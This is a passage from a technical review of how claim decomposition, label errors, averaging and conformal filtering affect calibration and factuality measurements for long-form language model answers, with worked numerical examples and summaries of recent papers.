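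These side effects are probably small in practice. When Fan and colleagues turned off the step that passes on doubt, the average AUROC for biographies fell only from 0.856 to 0.849. They tested ranking, not calibration, and because $W$ can exceed 1, the combined score must be converted before it can serve as a probability.

### A model that writes its own claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* presents CURE, a method that doesn't use a separate decomposer. CURE trains a small Llama 3.1 model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence. A prompt turns the list into the final answer. The verifier checks the claims as the model wrote them, so the confidence and the label apply to the same sentence. CURE doesn't need to match words, merge samples or write questions.

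The model still has to decide how much to put into each claim. The training data starts from hand-written examples, including one about the Haymarket Riot of 1886. That example lists the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, with a confidence of 0.4, and the vaguer claim that they killed several, with 0.95. A model that lists both claims counts nearly the same event twice, while one that lists only the vaguer claim will look more accurate. Another claim combines the number of men executed, the method and the date, and has a single confidence of 1.0.

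Small differences in wording can also change the confidence a lot. In another example from the paper, an answer assigns a confidence of 0.95 to the claim that most lithium-ion batteries last around 300 to 500 charge cycles, but 0.4 to the same statement without "most" two claims later. The example labels both claims correct.

The last stage of training rewards the model for each claim it writes:

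$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. Three true facts earn 1.2 as separate claims but only 0.4 as one merged claim. Three false facts lose 1.8 if separate and 0.6 if merged. On paper, then, the model gains by splitting what it is sure of and merging what it doubts. A list that fails automatic checks of format, relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to the reasoning gets −1, which discourages some padding, but none of these checks targets repetition. On a benchmark with reference claims, CURE covered about as much as the untrained model, so it did not simply retreat to a few safe statements.

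The choice of claims also complicates the comparison with other models. On biographies, 65.9% of CURE's claims were correct, against 45.7% for the untrained model. But CURE wrote its own claims, while VeriScore extracted the untrained model's, so the gain may partly reflect differences in how the text was split into claims. So may the differences in ECE, which was worse for CURE on biographies (0.189 against 0.124) and better on FactBench (0.136 against 0.162), a set of prompts chosen because they tend to produce errors. Running VeriScore on CURE's final answers as well would make the comparison fairer.

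One stage of CURE's training used pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, yet accuracy on biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7% after it. CURE drops claims rated below 0.8 before writing the final answer. If the accuracy figures cover only the remaining claims, much of the rise could come from better filtering rather than from generating more accurate claims.

Turning the list of claims back into prose can again attach a confidence score to more than the claim it was estimated for. In the Haymarket example, the claim that the court convicted eight defendants of conspiracy without evidence linking any of them to the bomb has a confidence of 0.99. The final answer attaches that 0.99 to a sentence that also says the trial is widely regarded as unjust, which is not part of the original claim.

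## Telling decomposition error from model miscalibration

If only 80% of the claims rated 0.9 are labeled true, the cause may be an overconfident model, claims altered during splitting, or wrong labels. Wrong labels produce a recognizable pattern, and a researcher who knows roughly how common they are can calculate how much of the gap they explain.

### How wrong labels bend a calibration curve

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false claims get the right label. A label is right if it fits the statement the model actually made, so when splitting the text alters a claim, a correct verdict on the altered claim can still be the wrong label.

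Of 1,000 claims with confidence 0.99, 990 are true and 10 are false. On average, 940.5 of the true ones and one of the false ones get the label "true", so the measured accuracy is 94.2%. Of 1,000 claims with confidence 0.10, 100 are true and 900 are false. On average, 95 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones get the label "true", so the measured accuracy is 18.5%.

In general, let $s$ be the share of true claims with the right label and $t$ the share of false claims with the right label. At confidence $p$, a calibrated model's claims are true with probability $p$ and false with probability $1-p$, so the measured accuracy is

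$$m(p) = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.90$, this comes to $0.10 + 0.85p$:

| Confidence | Measured accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.5% | Underconfident by 8.5 points |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | Underconfident by 2.5 points |
| 0.67 | 66.7% | None |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | Overconfident by 3.5 points |
| 0.99 | 94.2% | Overconfident by 4.8 points |

The model looks overconfident above a crossing point and underconfident below it. The crossing point is where $m(p) = p$:

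$$p^* = \frac{1-t}{(1-s)+(1-t)}$$

The earlier formula for mix-ups between people is a special case. If the verifier checks a different proposition for a fifth of the claims, and half of those propositions are true, $s$ and $t$ are both 0.9.

Decomposition errors can lower either rate. When a decomposer silently corrects or drops a wrong year, a false statement gets the label "true", which lowers $t$. When it drops "probably" from a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong, a justified statement gets the label "false", which lowers $s$.

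The effect on the ECE depends on where the confidences lie. If half the claims have confidence 0.99 and the other half have 0.10, these labels give an ECE of 0.067 for a model with no calibration error. If every claim has a confidence near 0.67, the ECE stays near zero.

Wrong labels can also hide real miscalibration. Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points everywhere. Of its claims rated 0.95, 85% are true, but wrong labels lower the measured accuracy to 82%, so the overconfidence looks like 13 points. Of its claims rated 0.30, 20% are true, but wrong labels raise the measured accuracy to 27%, so the overconfidence looks like 3 points.

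A researcher who adjusts the scores to fit such labels builds the label errors into the adjustment. The calibrated score of 0.99 becomes 0.94, which implies about six errors in 100 claims when there is only one.

If people check a sample of the labels, the researcher can estimate $s$ and $t$ and reverse the formula:

$$p = \frac{m - (1-t)}{s + t - 1}$$

A measured accuracy of 86.5% then becomes 90% after correction. The correction works only if the two rates are the same at every confidence level, and they may not be. For example, claims about obscure people may have low confidence and also be harder to check. Estimating the rates separately for high-confidence and low-confidence claims is safer.

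### How random label errors affect ranking

In an appendix to their paper on SALT, the benchmark that avoids label errors by using computer-generated problems, Amit and colleagues worked out how such errors affect the AUROC. They assume equal numbers of true and false items. If $e$ of the $N$ labels are wrong at random and the true AUROC is $A$, the expected shift is

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A - 1|$$

To see why, suppose one true item is relabeled as false. As a true item, it outscored, on average, a share $A$ of the $N/2$ false items, so relabeling it removes $AN/2$ correctly ordered pairs. As a "false" item, it is outscored by about half of the true ones, which adds back $N/4$. The net loss is $\frac{N}{4}(2A-1)$ out of $N^2/4$ pairs, or $(2A-1)/N$ per error.

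If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect score is measured as 0.90, a score of 0.80 as 0.74, and a score of 0.50 is unchanged. Random errors therefore shrink the differences between methods, and the best methods lose the most. Errors in the worst places could lower a score by twice as much, up to $2e/N$, because relabeling a true item that outranks every false one removes $N/2$ pairs.

Claims from long answers are rarely balanced, so the calculation needs extending. Let $a$ be the share of "true" labels that are right and $b$ the share of "false" labels that are right. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, then

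$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

The verifier described earlier correctly labels about 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If 70% of the claims are true, an actual AUROC of 0.80 will be measured as 0.75. If 95% are true, it will be measured as 0.64, because more than half of the claims the verifier labels false are true (47.5 of 92.5 per 1,000 claims). The same verifier therefore becomes less reliable for testing confidence estimates as models become more accurate.

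### Errors that the score and the label share

Random label errors shrink every method's AUROC by the same factor, so they don't change how the methods rank, but errors related to the scores can. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that a bias shared by the score and the label systematically skews AUROC comparisons. They then looked for such a bias on short-answer questions, using eight uncertainty methods, four models, four datasets and seven ways of deciding whether an answer is correct.

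Answer length can make a confidence method look better than it is. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, tends in its usual form to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length. A long correct answer therefore gets both low confidence and a "false" label, and the method appears to have caught an error. When tested with word-overlap labels, simply counting the tokens in each answer did about as well as serious methods, but it came last when a language model judged correctness.

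Santilli and colleagues had four people annotate each of 450 answers. Language model judges matched the human labels best, so they recommend using them. For claims, however, a better judge doesn't remove the problem, because sampling consistency and the verifier's output both depend on the text that the decomposer wrote.

Suppose we have 100 statements that someone won a prize in a given year. Sixty are true, and the other 40 have the right prize but the wrong year. Sampling consistency and a token-based score both give every statement a confidence of 0.6. The decomposer drops the year from 20 statements at random, 12 true and 8 false. All 20 shortened claims are true, and more of the re-sampled answers support them, so their sampling consistency rises to 0.9. Their token-based score stays at 0.6 because it comes from the original sentences.

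| | Sampling consistency | Token-based score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, labels for the original statements | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, labels for the extracted claims | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ECE, labels for the original statements | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ECE, labels for the extracted claims | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Neither method can tell true statements from false ones. Sampling consistency scores better on both measures in the usual test, which labels the extracted claims, but the token-based score is better calibrated on the original statements. A tool that shows confidence beside the text would put 0.9 next to eight wrong years, and the usual test would count all eight as successes.

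The same thing can happen if one language model does several jobs. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to judge answers and estimate uncertainty could inflate the method's performance, though they expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash graded its own answers and those of four other models.

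### Whether two graders agree

To check whether Gemini favored its own answers, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade part of the data. For each of four answering models, they took 400 claims and 400 sentences, half of which Gemini had marked correct. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and from 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. The graders agreed as often on Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers as on GPT-4o's, so there was no sign of favoritism.

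The gap between claims and sentences affects the earlier comparison between them. If we treat GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, kappa equals the factor $(a+b-1)$ in the formula above, because Gemini had marked exactly half of each sample correct. For Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, that factor is 0.84 for claims and 0.63 for sentences. Correcting for this shrinkage would raise the entailment score's AUROC on biographies from 0.79 to about 0.85 for claims, and from 0.68 to about 0.79 for sentences. The advantage of claims would fall from 0.11 to 0.06, so cleaner labels may explain a good part of the original advantage.

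The same figures give rough estimates of $s$ and $t$. If GPT-4o was always right and Gemini marked 72% of the claims as correct overall, Gemini gave the right label to about 97% of the true claims but only 79% of the false ones. A calibrated model's claims at confidence 0.10 would then have a measured accuracy of nearly 29%. These estimates probably overstate Gemini's errors, since some of the disagreements must be GPT-4o's mistakes. Bouchard and colleagues note that Gemini does better on tests with long documents.

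In another way, the agreement figures may be too reassuring. Both graders read the same extracted claim and the same Wikipedia article. If extraction dropped the date from the claim, both will correctly call it supported, and their agreement won't reveal that the original sentence was wrong.

### How often decomposition fails

In the same study, two authors also checked the decomposer by hand. They read 410 claims from 15 answers, three from the biographies and three from each of the four science and geography topics. Of these claims, 409 were faithful to the answer, and 13 could not be understood without the surrounding text. The decomposer omitted only three claims.

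At these rates, the effect on calibration would be small compared with the disagreement between graders. Suppose the one unfaithful claim and the 13 ambiguous ones all led the verifier to check a different proposition, and half of those propositions were true. At confidence 0.9, the measured accuracy would be off by 0.034 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.4 points.

The main limitation is the sample, because the 410 claims come from only 15 answers and are not independent. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for claims from one answer, they carry about as much information as 65 independent claims. Even finding no errors in 65 independent claims would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4.5%. The science and geography topics also had the longest Wikipedia articles, and the sample used only one decomposer.

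The three criteria don't cover several problems described in earlier sections. A merged claim, a trivial claim, or a claim that has lost its date can still be faithful and stand alone. Bouchard and colleagues measured ECE on the same kind of data but didn't examine whether the faulty claims had unusual confidence estimates or wrong labels.

*VetScore*, the method for checking veterinary answers, comes closer to measuring the consequences. It reports 11 problems in 120 passages. Five were the slight changes of meaning mentioned earlier, three were incomplete splits, two were unresolved references, and one was an uninformative claim. It reports no invented claims or omissions.

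Correcting the faulty lists and scoring them again changed their scores by an average of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006. Only three passages' scores changed by more than 0.1. Passages in the full dataset have about four claims each, so a single changed verdict would move an unweighted score by about a quarter. Most of the corrections therefore probably changed no verdict.

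This is good evidence that the errors of a recent decomposer (here, Gemini 3 Flash) can have little effect on an average. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because the score is the share of a passage's potential harm that the cited excerpts support and doesn't use confidence estimates. As with FActScore, wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel in such an average. The setting was also favorable, since the decomposer saw the preceding text back to the last heading and the verifier had short excerpts that the answer cited.

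*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, which measures calibration, also compares GPT's decompositions with manual ones on 30 samples and reports an error rate of 6.4%. This figure combines missing claims, overly fine splits and wrong labels, which have different effects. If all the errors were random wrong labels, equally common among true and false claims, measured accuracy at confidence 0.9 would be about 5 points too low, whereas if they were all missing claims, no label would be wrong. The researchers consider the rate manageable, but without a breakdown by error type, readers can't subtract its effect from the reported ECE.

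They also found 95% consistency over ten runs, but a stable decomposer can still be wrong, as in Yen's experiment on corrected years.

Other kinds of text are harder to split. *ReqGenX* (2026) found fewer than 3% unsupported claims in software requirements documents for most combinations of model and dataset. But the share of claims that passed an atomicity test ranged from 76% to 100%, and the share judged usable for later work from 71% to 97%. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports splitting every claim a second time because a decomposer's first pass often left several claims in one sentence.

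*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) had people and seven language models split German administrative texts, which are full of conditions. Agreement among the models, and between models and people, varied widely even after several rounds of improving the guidelines. The models often merged separate facts, left out conditions or overgeneralized. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and only three documents had two human annotators. Disagreement also isn't always error, since two different lists can both be faithful. Still, omitting the condition from a rule such as "applicants under 25 qualify if they live with their parents" loses much more than omitting a date from a biography.

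### When splitting makes verdicts worse

A well-formed claim can still get the wrong label if the verifier has the wrong evidence for it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 399 rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news. They used GPT-3.5 to split the rumors into 1,169 parts and reviewed the parts by hand. Annotators then labeled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it.

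A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged whether each whole rumor was true. The table gives its macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "true" and "false" verdicts:

| Input to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumor with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
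| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Splitting gave a clear gain of 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label, partly because correct labels for the parts give away much of the answer. Repeating all the evidence for every part gave a gain that could be due to chance. With the model's own labels, repeated evidence did much worse than not splitting, though the last two rows varied more between runs and seem to come from a smaller test set.

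Two other datasets had neither labels nor separate evidence for the parts. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no clear difference on COVID-Fact.

These are verdicts on whole rumors, but a calibration test needs labels for the parts, and the labels for the parts were poor. When the model judged parts using all the evidence, its macro-F1 over three verdicts (true, false and unverified) was 0.57, and it recognized only 31% of the false parts as false. Labels that miss so many false parts would distort a calibration curve far more than labels with the 95% and 90% figures in the worked example.

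Akhter and colleagues also found that the kind of error matters. A second, smaller model labeled 35% of the parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, and almost never identified a false part. Labeling so many parts unverified did limited harm to the verdicts on whole rumors when each part had its own evidence. In a calibration test that counts "unverified" as false, it would make many true claims count as errors and the answering model look overconfident.

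### Swapping the decomposer

A researcher can separate decomposition error from model miscalibration by changing only the decomposer. The original answers, re-sampled answers, scoring method, verifier and reference documents should all stay the same. A verifier that runs a new search for every claim would also change the evidence, so one reference document per answer is better. The researcher then scores and labels each decomposer's claims. Running one decomposer twice shows how much the results vary by chance.

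Comparing the overall ECE of each list isn't enough, because the lists give different weight to different parts of the text. Suppose each answer has an easy sentence, whose claims have confidence 0.95 and are true 95% of the time, and a hard one, whose claims have confidence 0.80 and are true half the time. A decomposer that takes two claims from each sentence gets an ECE of 0.15. One that takes six from the easy sentence and two from the hard one gets 0.075. If the researcher traces every claim to its source sentence and gives each sentence the same total weight, both ECEs are 0.15.

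Tracing also shows what changed within a sentence:

| Change after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | The scoring method is sensitive to wording or length |
| Label only | The verifier is sensitive to wording, or the score comes from the original sentence |
| Both | The claims contain different information |
| Neither | Any remaining gap comes from the model, or from an error common to all the decomposers |

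The last row shows why swapping decomposers is not enough. If every decomposer drops the same condition, the results will agree and all be wrong. A difference between two decomposers doesn't show which one is right either, since a merged claim is less likely to be true than its parts. The test therefore also needs a sample in which people correct the claims, as in *VetScore*, and then correct the labels.

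Suppose a group of claims has an average confidence of 0.90 and a measured accuracy of 78%. Correcting the claims by hand leaves the average confidence at 0.90 but raises the accuracy to 82%, and also correcting the labels raises the accuracy to 85%. Of the 12-point gap, 4 points come from the decomposer, 3 from the verifier and 5 from the model's confidence. These shares can depend on the order of the corrections, and their margins of error must be calculated from the number of answers, not the number of claims.

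No published study appears to have done this for calibration. Wanner and colleagues ran six decomposers on the same biographies but had no confidence scores. *FIZZ* (2024) compares several language models as decomposers, but for detecting summaries that contradict their source document. Bouchard and colleagues scored both sentences and claims from the same answers, but used only one decomposer for the claims, which they list as a limitation. Their answers, re-samples and reference articles would suit the test, and their scoring code is public. Much of the test would be running more decomposers on data like theirs, and the human corrections would take the most additional work.

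## Averaging, filtering and guarantees over claims

Sometimes a user needs one confidence score for a whole answer, or a version of the answer with the doubtful parts removed. Systems usually compute both from the scores of individual claims, so how the text is split into claims affects the result even if the user never sees them.

### What averaging hides

The simplest score for an answer is the average confidence of its claims, which researchers compare with the share of its claims that are true. An average gives each topic as much weight as it has claims. Suppose an answer covers Mara Lindqvist's education, where every claim has confidence 0.9, and her awards, where every claim has confidence 0.4:

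| Split | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| One claim for each topic | 0.65 |
| Ten claims for education, one for awards | 0.85 |
| One claim for education, ten for awards | 0.45 |

Splitting one topic into more claims gives it more weight in both the average confidence and the share of true claims, so all three averages could be well calibrated. A reader would still see 0.85 or 0.45 for the same text, depending on how it was split.

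Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel, as in the Llama3-8B biographies mentioned at the start. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports how much the ECE falls for other scores on biographies, in percentage points:

| Model and score | ECE per claim | ECE per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, sampling consistency | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, P(True) with context | 24.8 | 8.3 |
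| Mistral-7B, P(True) for the claim alone | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama3-8B, sampling consistency without silent answers | 37.4 | 35.8 |

The last score barely improves because nearly all its errors are overconfidence, so few of them cancel out. A high ECE per answer therefore suggests that the claim scores err in the same direction, but a low one doesn't show that they are reliable.

The Brier score falls even more, from 17.8 to 3.3 for the first row, but much of that drop comes from averaging the labels within each answer. If a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of the claims in each answer are true, the Brier score per claim is 0.24, because each label is either 0 or 1. The score per answer is zero, because the label is then the fraction of claims that are true, which is also 0.6.

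Averages can still help to choose between answers. Rejecting the 10% of Llama3-8B's biographies with the lowest claim-based confidence raised the share of true claims from 47.5% to 52.8%. Using semantic entropy computed on whole answers instead raised it only to 48.5%.

### Mean, minimum or product

Other rules for combining claims react differently to the split. Take five claims, four with confidence 0.9 and one with 0.4. Then suppose the decomposer either writes each claim twice or adds five trivial claims with confidence 1:

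| Rule | Five claims | Each claim written twice | Five trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The product of the per-claim confidences estimates the chance that every claim is true, assuming the claims are independent. Repeated claims break that assumption and make the product far too low. Both kinds of padding affect the minimum less, but one badly scored claim determines the result, and a longer list is more likely to contain one.

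Bouchard and colleagues measured how strongly the mean, the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average each correlated with the accuracy of an answer. The mean did best overall, although the geometric mean and the rank-weighted average each beat it in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

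The test favored the mean because an answer's accuracy was defined as the mean of its claim labels. The minimum or the product might have done better at predicting whether an answer contained any error at all. Bouchard and colleagues suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than average quality.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Claim scores also make it possible to edit an answer. Bouchard and colleagues tested a procedure for this from Mingjian Jiang and colleagues' work on graphs. The system drops every claim below a confidence threshold, and a language model writes a new answer from the rest. For biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90.

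These figures imply that the filter removed 38% of the true claims along with 82% of the false ones. Of every 1,000 claims, about 723 were true and 277 false. The filter kept 500, of which about 450 were true and 50 false.

Some of the gain could come from keeping trivial claims. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are trivial, true and ranked at the top, and the score orders the other 800 no better than chance. The top half would then contain the 200 trivial claims and 300 random others, and its accuracy would be 0.79. With 390 trivial claims, its accuracy would be 0.90, which would account for the full reported gain even though the score doesn't separate true substantive claims from false ones. The AUROC would be 0.77, close to the 0.79 that Bouchard and colleagues measured for their entailment score.

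It seems unlikely that there were that many trivial claims. Filtering out trivial and repeated claims with Core lowered the measured accuracy of ordinary Mistral biographies by only about 4 points. If the whole drop came from removing true trivial claims, those claims made up about 9% of the list. The same share in Gemini's biographies would explain about 3 of the 18 points gained. This is only a rough guide, because the Gemini and Mistral results used different decomposers as well as different models.

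The study by Bouchard and colleagues can't settle the question. It removes subjective claims before grading, but "Mara Lindqvist was a person" is objective and would stay. It doesn't measure how informative the surviving claims are. Applying the same filter to a list without trivial claims would show how much of the gain remains.

Rebuilding the text can introduce further changes. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* took claims from five sampled answers, kept those with high confidence and had GPT-4o combine them. The new biographies were only modestly more accurate than the originals, at 50.1% against 47.5% for Llama3-8B and 57.5% against 50.2% for Qwen2-7B. These scores are for the rebuilt text, whereas the 0.90 above seems to describe the surviving claims, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

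A rebuilt answer also looks more certain than the original because the doubtful parts are gone. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may rely on it too much, so their software also returns the original answer, along with each claim's score and whether the filter kept it.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold such as the median is arbitrary. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to set one so that the claims left in an answer are all true with a chosen probability. They used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a limit for new cases.

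The method needs a calibration set of $n$ answers whose claims already have scores and labels. For each answer $i$, the researcher finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-ranked false claim:

$$r_i = \max\{s(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i\}$$

An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible value. The researcher sorts these $n$ values and takes the one in position

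$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error and the brackets mean rounding up. That value becomes the threshold $\hat{q}$ for every new answer.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the target is 80%, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.70. A tenth answer from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten values are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling in one of the first eight, where a threshold of 0.70 removes all its false claims. In general,

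$$P(\text{every retained claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A target of 95% needs at least 19 answers. With only nine, the formula would require a tenth value, which doesn't exist.

The proof works for any confidence score, even random numbers. A poor score ranks some false claims near the top, which raises the threshold, so the filter deletes more true claims. Unlike calibration, conformal filtering doesn't require a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of truth.

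Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sources: FActScore biographies, questions typed into Google, and math problems. GPT-4 split the answers into claims, which the researchers labeled by hand. The best practical score measured how consistent each claim was with five newly sampled answers. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the method kept around half the claims. On math problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed about 10% of the claims.

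### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration answers and the new one would not change their joint probability. It also holds only on average, over both new prompts and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. A company that calibrates once on a small set could therefore get a share well below its target.

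The guarantee applies to the extracted claims as someone labeled them, not to the sentences in the original answer. If the decomposer drops a wrong year and the remaining claim is true, the guarantee still holds. That may be acceptable if the user sees only the rebuilt text, but marking the original sentence as verified would be misleading.

What a guarantee covers also depends on how claims are labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as true, so "Lindqvist was an inspiring teacher" could never count as an error. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts irrelevant and unverifiable claims as errors. A 90% guarantee therefore covers different errors in the two studies.

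Adding trivial true claims to a list raises the share of claims that pass the filter without changing the threshold, which depends only on the false claims. Keeping half the claims can therefore mean keeping very different amounts of information. Mohri and Hashimoto make this more likely by instructing GPT-4, in their prompt for stated confidence, to score obvious facts 1 and obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people, 0.

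A weaker version of the guarantee, which requires only that a certain fraction of the retained claims be true, such as 70% for biographies, is easier to distort. An answer with four true claims and four false ones falls short of 70%. If the decomposer splits the four true claims into ten, 10 of the 14 claims (71%) are true and the same answer passes. Mohri and Hashimoto state this version in terms of claims because, as they note, there is no agreed way to split a text.

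The rebuilt answer inherits the guarantee only if the model that writes it neither adds nor removes information. The text can also stop making sense after filtering. In one example, the original biography says that the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar had polio as a child. The filter deleted the mention of polio, but the rebuilt text still says "despite his condition" without explaining what the condition was.

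### More claims, more chances of error

The number of retained claims matters a great deal when all of them have to be true. If each one is true with probability 0.98 and they are independent, the chance that all are true is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

for five and 25 claims. To reach 0.90 with 25 independent claims, each would need a probability of about 0.996. Dependence changes the exact figure, but by the limits given earlier for merged claims, the chance for 25 claims could be as low as 0.50 or as high as 0.98.

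Conformal filtering calibrates on whole answers, so it doesn't need to assume that claims are independent. If the calibration answers have 25 claims each, the threshold already reflects the extra chances of error. But the guarantee can fail if someone changes the decomposer after calibration. For example, a threshold that meets a 90% target while leaving five claims per answer might leave 25 after the change. If errors were independent, only 60% of answers would then be free of them.

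Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, list a changed decomposer among the things that can break exchangeability. They tested a mismatch by filtering a small Qwen model's answers with a threshold calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large for math problems. Filtering with some entailment-based scores still met the target but kept far fewer true claims. The two sets of claims came from different answering models and differed in how they were split and labeled, so the test can't isolate the effect of changing the decomposer.

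Bouchard and colleagues found that thresholds transferred well between biographies and answers about science and geography when the scoring method stayed the same. They chose the threshold that maximized F1 on each dataset, and using the other dataset's threshold lowered F1 for claims by at most 0.028. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accepting every science and geography claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, as good as the tuned thresholds. They also used the same decomposer throughout, so they didn't test whether thresholds transfer between decomposers.

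### When an empty answer counts as correct

If the filter deletes every claim, the answer contains no false ones and counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) separates these cases. Let $N$ be the event that at least one claim survives and $S$ the event that no false claim survives:

$$\Pr(S) = 1 - \Pr(N) + \Pr(N)\Pr(S \mid N)$$

If 40% of answers are empty and 83% of the rest are fully correct, the share counted as correct is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.83, or about 0.90. The method then meets a 90% target even though about one in six non-empty answers contains an error. In all six of the paper's combinations of model and dataset, higher targets came with fewer non-empty answers.

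Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of answers that are non-empty and, among those, the share that are fully correct, which they call "non-vacuous" factuality. But an answer with a single trivial claim still counts as non-empty. Their measure of sufficient correctness is closer to what a user needs, because it tests whether the remaining text has enough correct information to answer the question. But sufficiency is hard to define for a biography, where the prompt doesn't specify which facts matter.

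In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but many more answers were empty.

### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Filtering claims one by one can leave an argument with a missing step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a math solution that computes a slope in two ways and then sets the results equal. The filter deletes one of the two computations but keeps the step that uses it.

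Coherent factuality replaces the requirement that each claim be true with the requirement that it follow from the earlier claims, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each possible threshold, the method first removes the claims that look too risky, then any claim that depends on a removed claim. It uses the conformal calculation to choose among the resulting sets of claims.

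On problems from the MATH dataset, coherent filtering kept close to 80% of the claims, and 90% of the filtered solutions were coherent and correct. Claim-by-claim filtering missed its targets when solutions had to be both coherent and correct. GPT's error rate on the questions was 28%. When GPT was given filtered solutions to complete, with a target of 95%, its error rate fell to 10% with coherent filtering but only to 26% with claim-by-claim filtering.

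This method also depends on how the text is split. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that some program can divide a text into claims, and they don't define where one claim ends. They found that GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions with many claims, so a finer split could make the graph less reliable. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops of claims that depended on each other.

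Biographies do have a simpler kind of dependence, because specific claims entail general ones. In the earlier example of token-based scores, the geometric mean was 0.80 for "Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998" and 0.75 for the same claim without the year. A threshold of 0.78 would delete the general claim and keep the specific one, so the doubtful claim about the medal would stay in the answer.

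### Averages over different groups

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for particular kinds of prompts. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) collected 8,541 names from a set of Google queries and had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write a biography of each person. They sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex.

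After ordinary Platt scaling of Llama's sampling consistency, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. Chance may explain some of the worst group's gap, since the highest of 77 results is likely to come from a small or unlucky group. But it can't explain most of it, because adding group membership to the scaling formula cut the worst gap to about 8 points.

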